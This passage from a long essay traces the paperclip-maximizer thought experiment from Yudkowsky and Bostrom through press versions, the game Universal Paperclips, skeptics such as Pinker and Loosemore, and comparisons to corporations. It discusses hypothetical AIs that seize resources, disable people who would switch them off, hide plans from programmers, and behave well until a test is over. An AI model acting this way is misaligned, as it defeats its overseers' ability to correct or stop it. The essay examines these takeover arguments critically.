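The February exchange is some evidence against Yudkowsky's later account. He advised anyone who wanted something besides paperclips not to build such a process, which suggests he assumed builders would get the goal they chose. The exchange also contains the best early statement of the orthogonality thesis in terms of paperclips. Keith Henson, another list member, suggested that a machine thinking about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, and end up making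 magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why any of that would matter to a mind that only wanted paperclips.

The best contemporary evidence for Yudkowsky's side is an email he sent in May 2003 to Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI because companies would give their machines selfish values. Yudkowsky (2003) replied that people fighting over which values to install were fighting over who got to commit suicide, "because the AI would not hear what they thought they had said". He rejected the assumption that anyone could make an AI that does anything. This fits his later account well, but in the same email he described the scary part as someone getting the definitions wrong, which is goal misspecification.

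He probably wasn't separating the two faults in 2003. The terms that now separate them spread with the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. An AI that "would not hear" its makers could have either fault. Yudkowsky wrote the earliest known sentence about an AI devoted to paperclips, and Bostrom wrote the earliest known explanation of how one might arise. No known text from 2003 uses the example for inner misalignment. Yudkowsky may well have had that in mind, but so far the evidence is mostly his memory.

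There is still a good case for "squiggle". A listener who hears about an AI that makes paperclips can easily assume that a factory owner asked for them, since factories do make paperclips. No one orders molecular squiggles, so that term avoids the assumption. The drawback is that "squiggle" has to be explained, and the story loses the familiar, harmless paperclip that gives it much of its force.

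### Why a superintelligence might want paperclips

Under both meanings, a machine could be brilliant and still have no goal except making paperclips. In 2012 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described this feature on his blog without discussing instructions. He thought it would be odd to call a paperclip maximizer a psychopath, because the word implies a departure from human norms, and those norms never applied to the machine.

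Yudkowsky defended the idea on the podcast by imagining that a being from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for each paperclip. People would become very good at making paperclips. They would also keep growing food, research better methods and guard against anyone who might interrupt production. He argued that a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same plans without any defect or odd wiring. It would only have to keep working out which policy leads to the most paperclips, which is a question of fact, and then carry out that policy.

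The bribe shows that planning skill can serve a pointless goal. It is less convincing evidence that a mind with no other goal would work smoothly, since the people in the example want the money for ordinary human reasons. Yudkowsky considered this a question of computer science, not intuition. He also thought "orthogonality" was a slightly unfortunate name, because making people smarter can change what they value. He claimed that it is possible for a mind to get smarter without its goals changing.

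He noticed that people disbelieve the example for two opposite reasons. Those who respect intelligence wonder why something so clever would bother with paperclips. Those who think of computers as lifeless find the paperclips easy to believe and the power hard to believe. Harris gave the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson as an example of the second group, since Tyson had said he would simply unplug the machine or shoot it. Yudkowsky suggested that Tyson imagine himself in a box with a less intelligent captor pointing a gun at him, a situation in which Tyson wouldn't start by shouting demands.

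Yudkowsky has also used the paperclip maximizer to illustrate instrumental convergence. In a summary of his views quoted by Econlib (2016), the machine does not hate people, but they contain atoms it could use, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. The summary adds that such a machine would want to persuade its programmers of things, whereas the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" would have no reason to.

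### Exactly one million paperclips

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the example to a much wider audience and made it more specific. An AI that manages a factory has the final goal of maximizing paperclip production, and it converts first the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. Yudkowsky later called the factory a distortion, but it appears in Bostrom's own book. Bostrom used the example to illustrate "infrastructure profusion", in which a machine turns everything it can reach into equipment for serving its goal.

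Bostrom argued that limiting the number of paperclips would not solve the problem. An AI told to make *at least* a million can never be completely certain that it has done so, so it will keep making more. An AI told to make *exactly* a million has a reason to stop there, but it can keep recounting and inspecting them, and it can build more computers to look for obscure ways it might have failed. His 2012 paper made the point briefly with 32 paperclips, and the book developed it at length.

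Suppose the AI scores 1 if it has made exactly a million paperclips and 0 if it hasn't, and nothing else counts. After its first count, it estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the number is wrong. A recount catches a real error nine times in ten and never reports a false one, and the AI can fix any error it catches. The benefit of another recount is then 0.9 times the chance that the number is wrong.

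| Recounts that found nothing | Chance the number is still wrong | Benefit of one more recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 1 in 991 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,901 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 1 in 99,001 | 0.000009 |

The benefit of recounting falls quickly but never reaches zero. If the AI gives up nothing it cares about by recounting, it always prefers another recount to stopping.

Even a small penalty for each recount makes the AI stop. If the penalty is 0.0005 on the same scale, the AI recounts twice and stops, because a third recount is worth only 0.00009. If it is one trillionth, the AI stops after ten. In this simple form of the story, the AI recounts forever only if it has no other concern.

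Bostrom, though, had in mind doubts that are harder to resolve than a miscount: the AI might have false memories, or might have hallucinated the whole production run. If it puts the chance of this at one in a billion, more recounts with the same sensors won't help, so it has a reason to build new instruments and bigger computers to investigate. An AI that values only its million paperclips places no value on anything else on Earth, so even a one-in-a-billion improvement in the odds that they exist outweighs all of it.

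Designers could penalize the AI for using resources, but they would have to include the right ones. If the penalty covers only electricity, the AI may save electricity and use up something else. Similarly, the household robot neglected the cat because its makers had left the cat out of the score.

Bostrom considered two other repairs. One is to accept any number of paperclips between 999,000 and 1,001,000, but the AI still can't be certain that the number is within the range. The other is to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Running an ordinary production line and counting once might give a 99% chance, which meets the threshold. Converting the planet would also meet it, and nothing in the rule makes the AI choose the modest plan. This argument is weaker than the one against the maximizer, because it shows only that the rule permits a catastrophe. Bostrom warned that it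 is much easier to convince oneself that one has found a solution than to find one, though he did not claim that the problem had no solution.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the smiling faces

Along with the paperclip factory, Bostrom's book discusses an older example, a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Russell and Norvig's textbook credits Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, with suggesting that such a program might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. In Bostrom's version, the material the program uses includes the bodies of the people who wanted the hypothesis solved.

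Minsky's example isolates instrumental convergence better than the paperclips do. Many mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the goal is an ordinary human one, and the proof itself would hurt nobody. All the harm comes from taking resources to build computers. With paperclips, a listener can blame the goal for being silly or picture people drowning in paperclips, and either reaction can hide the point about resources.

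Yudkowsky's example of smiling faces is closer to the problem he says he meant by paperclips. Hibbard had proposed that machines first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers then build what they learned into the machines' values. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence built this way might end up "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces", a phrase from 2008 that LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* quotes.

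This plan could fail in two ways. The first is goal misspecification. Smiles are a proxy for happiness, so a machine that recognized human smiles perfectly could still pursue them in ways that make people miserable. The second is that the machine may have learned something other than human smiles. If all its training examples are photographs of people, "a smiling person" and "a smile-shaped pattern" fit them equally well, so a microscopic pattern with no person attached could score as high as a real face. The agent that followed an expert instead of visiting the spheres in order failed in this second way.

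Yudkowsky argued that the problem applied to learning from labeled examples and rewards in general, and that Hibbard could always avoid it by appealing to some unspecified better algorithm. Hibbard (2006) replied that Yudkowsky had not shown that the problem was general. Both had a point. One imagined failure doesn't show that every such system will fail, and better examples, such as pictures of statues and masks labeled as not happy, would rule out some of the wrong lessons. But somebody has to think of those examples, and appealing to a better algorithm doesn't identify the missing ones.

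*Superintelligence* also has a smile example, in which an AI told to make people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent grins. The AI is told its goal rather than learning it, so this is a plain wish story. The table shows which of the five claims a listener could get from each version without further explanation.

| Version | Objective omits something | Intelligence doesn't supply good goals | Reasons to gain resources or resist change | Training may give another goal | Hard to correct |
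|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's message, March 2003 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bostrom's arbitrary goal, 2003 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bostrom's programming mistake, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Squiggle maximizer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Exactly one million paperclips | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Riemann hypothesis machine | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
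| Smiling faces, learned from examples | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. The squiggle maximizer gets a "yes" for training only because people who tell the story now include the failed attempt to install another goal. Without that detail, it would be the same story as the March 2003 message, except with smaller paperclips. "Partly" under correction means that a listener can infer that the machine would resist, but the story doesn't show it resisting.

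Bostrom has not insisted on one reading. In an interview in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he called the example "a stand-in for a wider category of possible failures", in which someone asks a system for one thing, the results are good at first, and then no one can control it. He again set the example in a factory and called it a cartoon. He said that almost any goal could replace the paperclips, and that pursuing it to the maximum would eliminate everything people cared about unless they specified it very carefully.

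Ford asked why a superintelligence wouldn't change its goals, as people do. Bostrom repeated his 2003 argument but added that a machine at roughly the human level might accidentally scramble its goals while trying to improve its own thinking. The result would be close to Yudkowsky's random goal, though the cause would be different. Still, Bostrom took the paperclip story as a lesson in specifying goals with great care. That same year, Yudkowsky told Harris that a badly chosen instruction was not the problem he was worried about.

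## The paperclip in the press, in a game and in mockery, 2014 to 2026

Newspapers and magazines brought the paperclip maximizer to people who would never read a philosophy paper, but they had room for only a small part of the argument. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, covered the American release of Bostrom's book and kept a fair amount of the argument. Her machine starts by collecting paperclips, then improves its own algorithm because greater intelligence would help it get more. Soon it is buying and stealing paperclips, and perhaps turning the Earth into a factory. A reader could learn the idea of instrumental convergence from this without knowing the term. But Chen also described the danger as an agent that "lacks common sense", and summarized the story as "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race." Both phrases suggest that a more sensible machine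 or a more careful programmer would have avoided the disaster.

The Economist ran its version in 2016, in an article that Innovation Toronto reposted as *Frankenstein's paperclips*. In this version the AI "decides to amass" paperclips without being told to. The magazine's serious point was that AIs need not have human-like motives, which is also how Bostrom first used the example in 2003. Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind, told the magazine that the scenario was "unrealistic" but that Bostrom was right to ask what would motivate an AI. Few later critics distinguished so clearly between the story as a forecast and the problem it illustrates.

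Elon Musk swapped the paperclips for strawberries in an interview that Vanity Fair published in 2017. His AI keeps getting better at picking strawberries until that is all it wants to do, and it covers the world in strawberry fields. A farmer might well want a machine to pick strawberries, so the goal no longer looks arbitrary. Even *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016), a philosopher's careful reply to Bostrom, opens with an "enterprising paperclip company" that happens to build the first real AI.

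In the version that spread most widely, someone tells an AI to make paperclips. Bostrom picked paperclips in 2003 because they were arbitrary, but a company that sells them has an ordinary reason to want them, and its mistake was to leave out "but not too many". Listeners learn from this version that an objective can omit things people care about, which the Midas story already taught. They don't learn the orthogonality thesis, which they most need to answer the objection that such a clever machine would know better.

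Other versions lost even more. RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* (2023) put the paperclip maximizer among "the most extreme sci-fi speculations" and complained that such scenarios assume a superintelligent AI will "invariably turn evil". In Lehmann's (2026) interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, the AI entrepreneur said the public fears systems that "come alive", realize people are exploiting them and rise up. He called this nonsense. Bostrom would presumably agree, since he chose paperclips to get away from rebellious machines. But Kaplan may have been right about what the public feared. The Economist had explained "robust and beneficial" AI, a phrase from an open letter that Bostrom's supporters signed, as AI that does not "turn evil".

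### Playing the maximizer

In October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game in which the player acts as an AI that makes paperclips. Wired reported that 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days, most of them to the end.

At first the player clicks a button to make one paperclip at a time. Selling paperclips brings in money for wire and for machines that do the clicking. The AI also needs computing power, which requires its owners' trust. It earns that trust by reaching production targets, and later it can earn more by curing cancer, bringing about world peace or giving its supervisors money. Once it has enough trust, it can release the HypnoDrones, supposedly a new form of advertising, which put humanity under its control. Prices and customers then disappear from the screen.

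In the second stage, drones gather the Earth's matter and turn it into wire, factories turn the wire into paperclips, and solar farms supply the power. The available matter is six octillion grams, about the real mass of the planet. In the third stage, the player launches probes that copy themselves, and divides a limited number of design points among speed, exploration, copying and other abilities. Some copies drift away from the goal and fight the rest. When no other matter is left in the universe, the player can dismantle the probes, the factories and finally the AI's own computers to make the last few paperclips. The count stops at 30 septendecillion, a 3 followed by 55 zeros.

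*Bostrom's Basilisk*, Rhizome's review from that November, describes well what playing the game feels like. The reviewer complains of sore joints and quotes late-night texts from a friend, including "I can cure cancer soon" and "my eyes hurt". The reviewer also noticed that players have to retrain themselves early on to maximize paperclips instead of wealth. Money matters in the game only because it buys production, and it becomes worthless once the AI can take what it needs.

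Players therefore work out instrumental convergence for themselves, because they soon want processors and trust without being told to. The cure for cancer is a particularly good touch, because the AI really does cure it, but only to get closer to releasing the drones. Bostrom's warning that an agent may cooperate for as long as cooperation serves its goal is easier to believe once players have done it themselves. The ending also corrects the common misreading that the AI wants to survive for its own sake. Once its own parts are the only material left, a player who wants the full count takes it apart.

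The game doesn't explain how an AI would come to have such a goal, since the player just finds a button marked "Make Paperclip". It also can't show that a machine would behave like this, because people play for a human reason, the enjoyment of watching a number go up, much as the people in Yudkowsky's story about the million-dollar bribe made paperclips for the money. As an illustration, though, it has an advantage over the press versions, because the player making the paperclips is not stupid and knows that the people in the game would object.

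The Rhizome reviewer also read the thought experiment as a horror story about capitalist accumulation, but ended by asking how likely it is that such an advanced AI would still be unable to interpret its creators' intentions, and whether it wouldn't see the value of minds so different from its own. The first question is the standard doubt, and people have been raising it for much longer than the second. The second assumes that the AI values something besides paperclips, or at least finds people useful for making them.

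### "Artificially stupid"

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk given in Zagreb and published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski joked that a paperclip maximizer would spend its time writing poems about paperclips and arguing about them online. His serious point was that complex minds may tend to have complex motives. He also recalled a brilliant roommate who mostly lay around playing video games. The roommate is a reason to doubt that every intelligent agent will seek power, but he is also an awkward example for Cegłowski's side, because his intelligence did not give him worthwhile goals.

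Richard Loosemore, a mathematician and physicist at Wells College, gave the objection its most elaborate form in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), where he gave mocking names to the stories he attacked. The Maverick Nanny is an AI that has to make people happy and puts them all on a dopamine drip, whatever they say. The Smiley Tiling Berserker is the machine from Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard, which fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard had already complained in 2006 that this machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

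Loosemore argued that the fault lies in a hidden assumption, which he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Any real AI, he argued, would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts have vague edges, its information may be out of date, and it has to cut searches short when it runs out of time or memory. If the programmers told the Nanny that the drip was exactly the kind of conclusion that faulty reasoning produces, the story would work only if the Nanny replied that it didn't care. Loosemore thought a machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were infallible would contain a contradiction, and that a superintelligence would notice this and redesign itself to remove it.

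He blamed the assumption on a design in which an AI reasons with explicit logical statements and maximizes an explicit score. He preferred systems that decide by balancing many weak constraints at once, so that no single badly written goal can determine the decision. He said there were no working general intelligences of the first kind, while about seven billion people were examples of the second.

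In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker groups the paperclips with Midas and the genie and calls all such scenarios "self-refuting". He says they assume that people are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that the AI is brilliant enough to rewire brains yet so dim that it wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He compares such an AI to a robot in the television comedy *Get Smart* that hears "Kill the light" and shoots the lamp. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes a sharper version of the argument, in which a system that pursued paperclips while "oblivious to every other goal" would be "artificially stupid".

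"Oblivious" there can describe someone who doesn't know that a neighbor is trying to sleep or, more loosely, someone who knows and plays the drums anyway. Pinker's *Get Smart* robot doesn't know what people want, whereas the paperclip maximizer, at least in Bostrom's version, knows and disregards it.

Pinker himself gave the best reason for separating intelligence from goals. Earlier in the same article, he asks why superintelligent robots would want to enslave anyone, and he answers that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", since being smart is not the same as wanting something. This is most of the orthogonality thesis. A few paragraphs later, he says that intelligence is the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. That may be so, but an agent can only balance the goals it has, and balancing them well will not add human safety if it is missing.

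His premise about testing is harder to answer because it concerns the engineers, who do test things. The usual reply is that an agent clever enough to recognize a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over. No version of the paperclip story can show how often real systems do this, because that is a factual question.

The argument over Pinker's chapter soon became personal. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, the writer Phil Torres accused Pinker of misrepresenting ideas and misquoting sources. After Torres repeated the attack in Salon, Pinker answered in an email, which Why Evolution Is True published in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He wrote that Torres offered no defense against his arguments, only appeals to the authority of people who agreed with Torres.

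### A machine that understands and is not moved

Bostrom had addressed the objection in *Superintelligence*, four years before Pinker's book. He describes an AI whose final goal is to make people happy and which therefore plans to record one minute of drugged bliss and play it to digital minds forever. He imagines a reader objecting that a superintelligence must understand that nobody meant this. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he answers, but its goal is to make us happy as its code defines happiness, not to do what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the code. It will care about their intentions only as far as knowing them helps it reach that goal, for instance by letting it work out what to hide from them.

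*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong reply to Loosemore, makes the same point about the Nanny. The AI believes the protests and learns that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but it carries on because nobody programmed it to want what they want.

Protest can change a machine's beliefs without changing its plan. Suppose a machine's makers want exactly one of two plans, a dopamine drip or ordinary life. Two equally intelligent machines start out 90% sure that the makers want the drip, and after the makers protest, both lower that chance to 1%. The first machine scores a plan by how much dopamine it produces, which is 100 units for the drip and 30 for ordinary life, so it still chooses the drip. The second scores a plan by the chance that the makers want it, so it switches to ordinary life.

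| Goal | Plan | Score before the protest | Score after the protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Drip | 100 | 100 |
| Dopamine | Ordinary life | 30 | 30 |
| What the makers want | Drip | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| What the makers want | Ordinary life | 0.10 | 0.99 |

Both machines accept that they were wrong about the makers, so neither treats its reasoning as infallible, but only the second changes its plan. The protest is excellent evidence about what the makers want, but it gives the first machine no new information about dopamine. Loosemore's contradiction arises if a goal is a conclusion the machine reached and could therefore doubt. The first machine's goal is the measure it uses to rank its options, and knowing that it makes mistakes gives it a reason to check its dopamine readings more carefully.

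The obvious response is to build the second machine, and Loosemore's paper is strongest on this point. He suggested code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and worried that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains so that they were delighted with it. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. He was right about the machine he described, but Yudkowsky's machine was told to maximize a quantity, and rewiring the programmers would increase it. A rule to ask first, if it covers every action, is a better design than a reward for approval. The designers would still have to decide what counts as asking, since a machine can describe a terrible plan in a way that gets it approved.

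Rob Bensinger, later of MIRI, gave this side of the dispute its slogan in 2013 with an essay called "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He also argued that designers can't rely on a superintelligence to understand the instruction "do what I mean", because they must install the goal before the superintelligence exists and can't ask it how to write its code. If the early system has only a crude notion of what people mean, it may grow into a superintelligence that understands the phrase perfectly and still pursues the crude notion.

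This point was stronger in 2013 than it is now. It assumes that an AI system will understand human meaning well only after changing its goals has become dangerous or impossible. Language models acquired much of that understanding while people could still retrain them. Designers therefore no longer have to define happiness from scratch in a programming language, but they still have to make the system act on what it understands.

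In 2019, Stuart Russell answered several skeptics by name in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. One was the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had called it impossible for a program to be smart enough to subvert human society to achieve goals set by humans, without understanding the problems it was causing them. Russell replied that the machine may well be aware of those problems, but they are "none of its concern". If the best plan for reaching the stated goal hurts people, the goal must have left out something they value. He compared the machine to a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

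Russell went a little too far in calling such behavior "inevitable". It follows if a machine pursues a fixed and incomplete goal as well as it can, which is how he described the standard way to build AI. Brooks could reply that people might build AI differently, and Russell was urging them to do so by building machines that are unsure of their goals.

That autumn the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in Scientific American. They argued that people's drive to dominate comes from evolution, so a machine would lack it unless somebody built it in. Russell and several other researchers discussed the argument on LeCun's Facebook page, where Russell described a robot that is rewarded only for bringing coffee. Someone might switch the robot off on the way, but it has a button that would disable that person first.

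Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is 1 in 1,000. The robot's expected value is 0.999 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses. It feels no hatred or fear, and it may understand exactly how its owner would react. This is an example of instrumental convergence, even though the robot's goal is only a cup of coffee.

LeCun answered that the robot would no longer have a reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. In the example, a safeguard could be a penalty of 0.01 for pressing the button. Pressing it is then worth 0.99, and the robot leaves the person alone. If the chance of a switch-off rises to 1 in 50, leaving the person alone is worth only 0.98, so the robot presses the button again unless the penalty is larger.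 A penalty of 1 would be enough at any level of risk, but it applies only to that button, and the robot might lock the kitchen door instead.

This is a better objection than Pinker's "artificially stupid" because it relies on the designers' good sense rather than the machine's. Russell and LeCun more or less agreed that a powerful machine with only a simple fixed goal would be dangerous, but they disagreed about how hard it is to avoid building one. LeCun expected designers to add safeguards as problems turned up, as they do with other technologies. Russell doubted that they could list the safeguards in advance or count on adding more once the machine had a reason to stop them.

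A few weeks later, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a different doubt in the New York Times. Discussing Russell's example of a climate-control system that lowers carbon dioxide by getting rid of people, she questioned whether a machine could have superhuman general intelligence without common sense. She argued that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, social life and values, and that nobody has shown it can be separated from them. If she is right, a machine that understands people well enough to outwit them will probably come to share some of their concerns. The orthogonality thesis would then be true in principle but nearly useless in practice. This would offer little reassurance, however, if the machine resembled the clever and wicked people Bostrom mentioned in 1998, who have plenty of common sense.

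Petersen offered the most interesting philosophical version, which began by asking what the goal of maximizing paperclips means. Do staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometers long, or paperclips that would snap on first use? If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, the maximizer has to leave some paper in the world, and probably some people who use it. No programmer could settle all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is. Petersen argued that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it, by looking for the version that best fits everything else the agent believes and wants. A machine that did this might become ethical.

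To show that a goal can be irrational, he borrowed a character called Hortense, who cares about her pain except when it falls on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save on anesthetic. When Tuesday comes she is horrified and cancels, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Hortense works against herself, and a more coherent agent would drop the indifference to future Tuesdays.

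The paperclip maximizer doesn't have this problem, because its goal never changes. Petersen conceded that coherence alone may not be enough, since a consistent tyrant could seek to maximize suffering, so he also relied on beliefs about what unites an agent over time. His questions about staples have held up better than his conclusion. They show that even the most famous example of a simple goal isn't simple, and that someone or something must fill in the details. If those details are filled in badly, the result is Yudkowsky's molecular squiggles.

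The objection therefore refutes the idea of a machine that wrecks the world because it took an instruction too literally. Some press versions describe such a machine, and Pinker was entitled to laugh at them. The objection does not apply to a machine that understands the instruction as its makers do but has a different goal.

In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) politely declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", and his first example was the paperclip maximizer that uses people's bodies for material.

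Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, responded to Pinker mainly on capability. In 2018 Pinker had described each AI system as an idiot savant, with little ability to handle problems it was not set up to solve. Alexander listed Pinker's later doubts about progress and how each had turned out. In a 2022 debate, for example, Pinker had guessed that larger models would not overcome failures such as GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do it easily, and by the time of the letter an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is a strong reply to someone who thinks machines will never be able to do what the paperclip maximizer does, but it doesn't address what goals those machines would have.

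Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay published that November. The essay opens with an ending from "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped write, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. The scenario doesn't involve paperclips, so anyone who wants to rebut it has to address the AI's reason for removing people and can't simply point to a silly goal.

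### Larson on what thought experiments reveal

In Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026), the computer scientist Erik Larson made the broader complaint that thought experiments like Bostrom's reveal less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) had made a similar claim in April about stories in which AIs develop a will to survive and seize resources.

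Larson doesn't dismiss all thought experiments, and his own examples help to test his claim. He starts with Leibniz, who imagined walking into a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another, with nothing to explain a perception. He also discusses Einstein, who at 16 wondered what the world would look like if he ran alongside a beam of light. Leibniz's argument relies on the intuition that an explanation of perception ought to be visible from inside the mill, so it may not convince someone who lacks that intuition. Einstein's question led to a mathematical theory whose predictions other people could check.

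Some of the argument behind the paperclips doesn't depend on intuition either. The robot with the coffee presses the button because 1 is more than 0.999. Bostrom's point that an agent judges a change of goal by its current goal is a short deduction. Replacing the paperclips with digits of pi doesn't change that deduction, though it makes the story less vivid.

Larson has a stronger case on the next step. Both results apply to an agent that maximizes a fixed score, and neither gives any reason to think companies will build one. People who find the story frightening tend to assume they will. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who examined the classic arguments closely and sympathetically, had a similar worry. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he thought they often relied on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy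 thought experiments, and he wasn't sure these counted as strong evidence.

One defense is that the stories were never supposed to be evidence. In the comments under the LessWrong version of Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a reader wrote that the scenarios are "merely illustrative" of a large number of possible failures, so showing how to prevent one of them proves little. That is fair, but it means that the claim about a large number of failures needs support from something other than the stories. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* makes roughly the same defense in its title, and uses the AI that counts its million paperclips again and again only to explain instrumental convergence.

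Larson could have found some support in the story's history. Bostrom picked a goal with no malice in it, yet within a few years writers were attacking him for assuming that AI would turn evil. The old fear of a rebellious servant was evidently strong enough that they read it into a story meant to replace it. But the skeptics relied on intuition too. Hibbard, Loosemore and Pinker all found it absurd that anything so clever could do anything so pointless, an intuition that comes from knowing people, the only highly intelligent agents anyone had met when they wrote. If thought experiments about AI mostly reveal what we already believe about minds, we have as much reason to distrust the skeptics' intuition as the fear of a rebellious AI.

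## Corporations as misaligned optimizers, 2013 to 2026

Several writers have used the corporation to answer the skeptics who, thinking of people, couldn't imagine a brilliant mind with a pointless goal. They argue that everyone already deals with corporations, which can do far more than any single person and pursue a much narrower aim.

Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, thought robots were very unlikely to take over the world. He complained that few people notice that companies are artificial agents that already exist. *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post about "unfriendly AI", describes an AI that uses people as components, then says that readers probably belong to one already.

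The slogan came in 2013, with Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. (The singularity is the supposed moment when machine intelligence grows beyond human control.) The essay starts from a scenario in which people press a button whenever an AI gives a right answer. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have the button pressed very rapidly. The essay argues that "we already have one of those" in the form of firms that maximize profit. These firms have added a lot of value to the world, but they also do harm in many important cases, and they are very good at getting what they need. Perhaps pursuing profit was for a long time close to improving people's lives, though never the same thing.

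In the essay, firms first made money by creating new products and improving their customers' lives, and later found that they could reshape the planet to suit themselves. The household robot that neglected the cat followed the same course. The account neatly illustrates how a proxy can work well for a long time and then fail, but it is a guess, described in the essay as "hastily thrown together". The essay gives no evidence of when the change happened, or whether it did.

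### Chiang's strawberries and Stross's slow AIs

The comparison reached a much larger audience in December 2017, when the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) published *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Chiang discussed Elon Musk's story of the strawberry-picking AI and asked why so many technologists believe it when most people find it absurd. He suggested that technologists are used to companies that behave this way, because they run them. The AI in the story grows exponentially and destroys its competitors until it has a monopoly, which Chiang said is what every technology startup would like to do.

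Chiang's main concept was "insight", the ability to ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He argued that corporations lack it, as the strawberry AI does. The people who run a company presumably have insight, but under capitalism they aren't rewarded for using it, and they learn to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever the market decides. Governments are supposed to provide oversight from outside, but Chiang thought they had left the internet almost entirely unregulated. He called for companies to behave better than the AIs their founders fear, not for an end to capitalism.

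Another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave that month at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He read out an eighteenth-century legal definition of a corporation as many individuals united into one body that never dies and can act in some respects as an individual, and asked whether it sounded like a piece of software. Each company has an overt goal, such as brewing beer or selling life insurance, but Stross argued that they all share the implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company that fails to do so goes bankrupt or is absorbed by a bigger one.

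Corporations illustrate instrumental convergence better than any of the wish stories. Brewers and insurers have quite different goals, but both need money and benefit from favorable laws. Stross's longest example was the car industry. Cars need roads, fuel and towns that suit drivers better than pedestrians, so car companies lobby for favorable laws and pay bribes when they can get away with it. He counted about 1.25 million road deaths a year as a side effect of the effort to sell new cars.

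Stross also made two concessions that are missing from his slogan. The car industry looks like a maximizer only when combined with oil, road building and accident insurance. Real companies, unlike the paperclip maximizer, also have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge.

Readers took to the idea quickly. One commenter on MetaFilter's *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) joked about wanting to marry Chiang's essay. Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang* (2017) presented the essay as a diagnosis of Musk's "repressed terror of runaway corporations", and a later Boing Boing (2017) post found the same diagnosis in Stross's talk. Three different claims thus became linked: that companies prove misaligned optimizers can exist, that people should regulate companies instead of worrying about superintelligence, and that the fear of AI is really guilt or anxiety about business.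 Somebody could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

### Profit as a badly chosen objective

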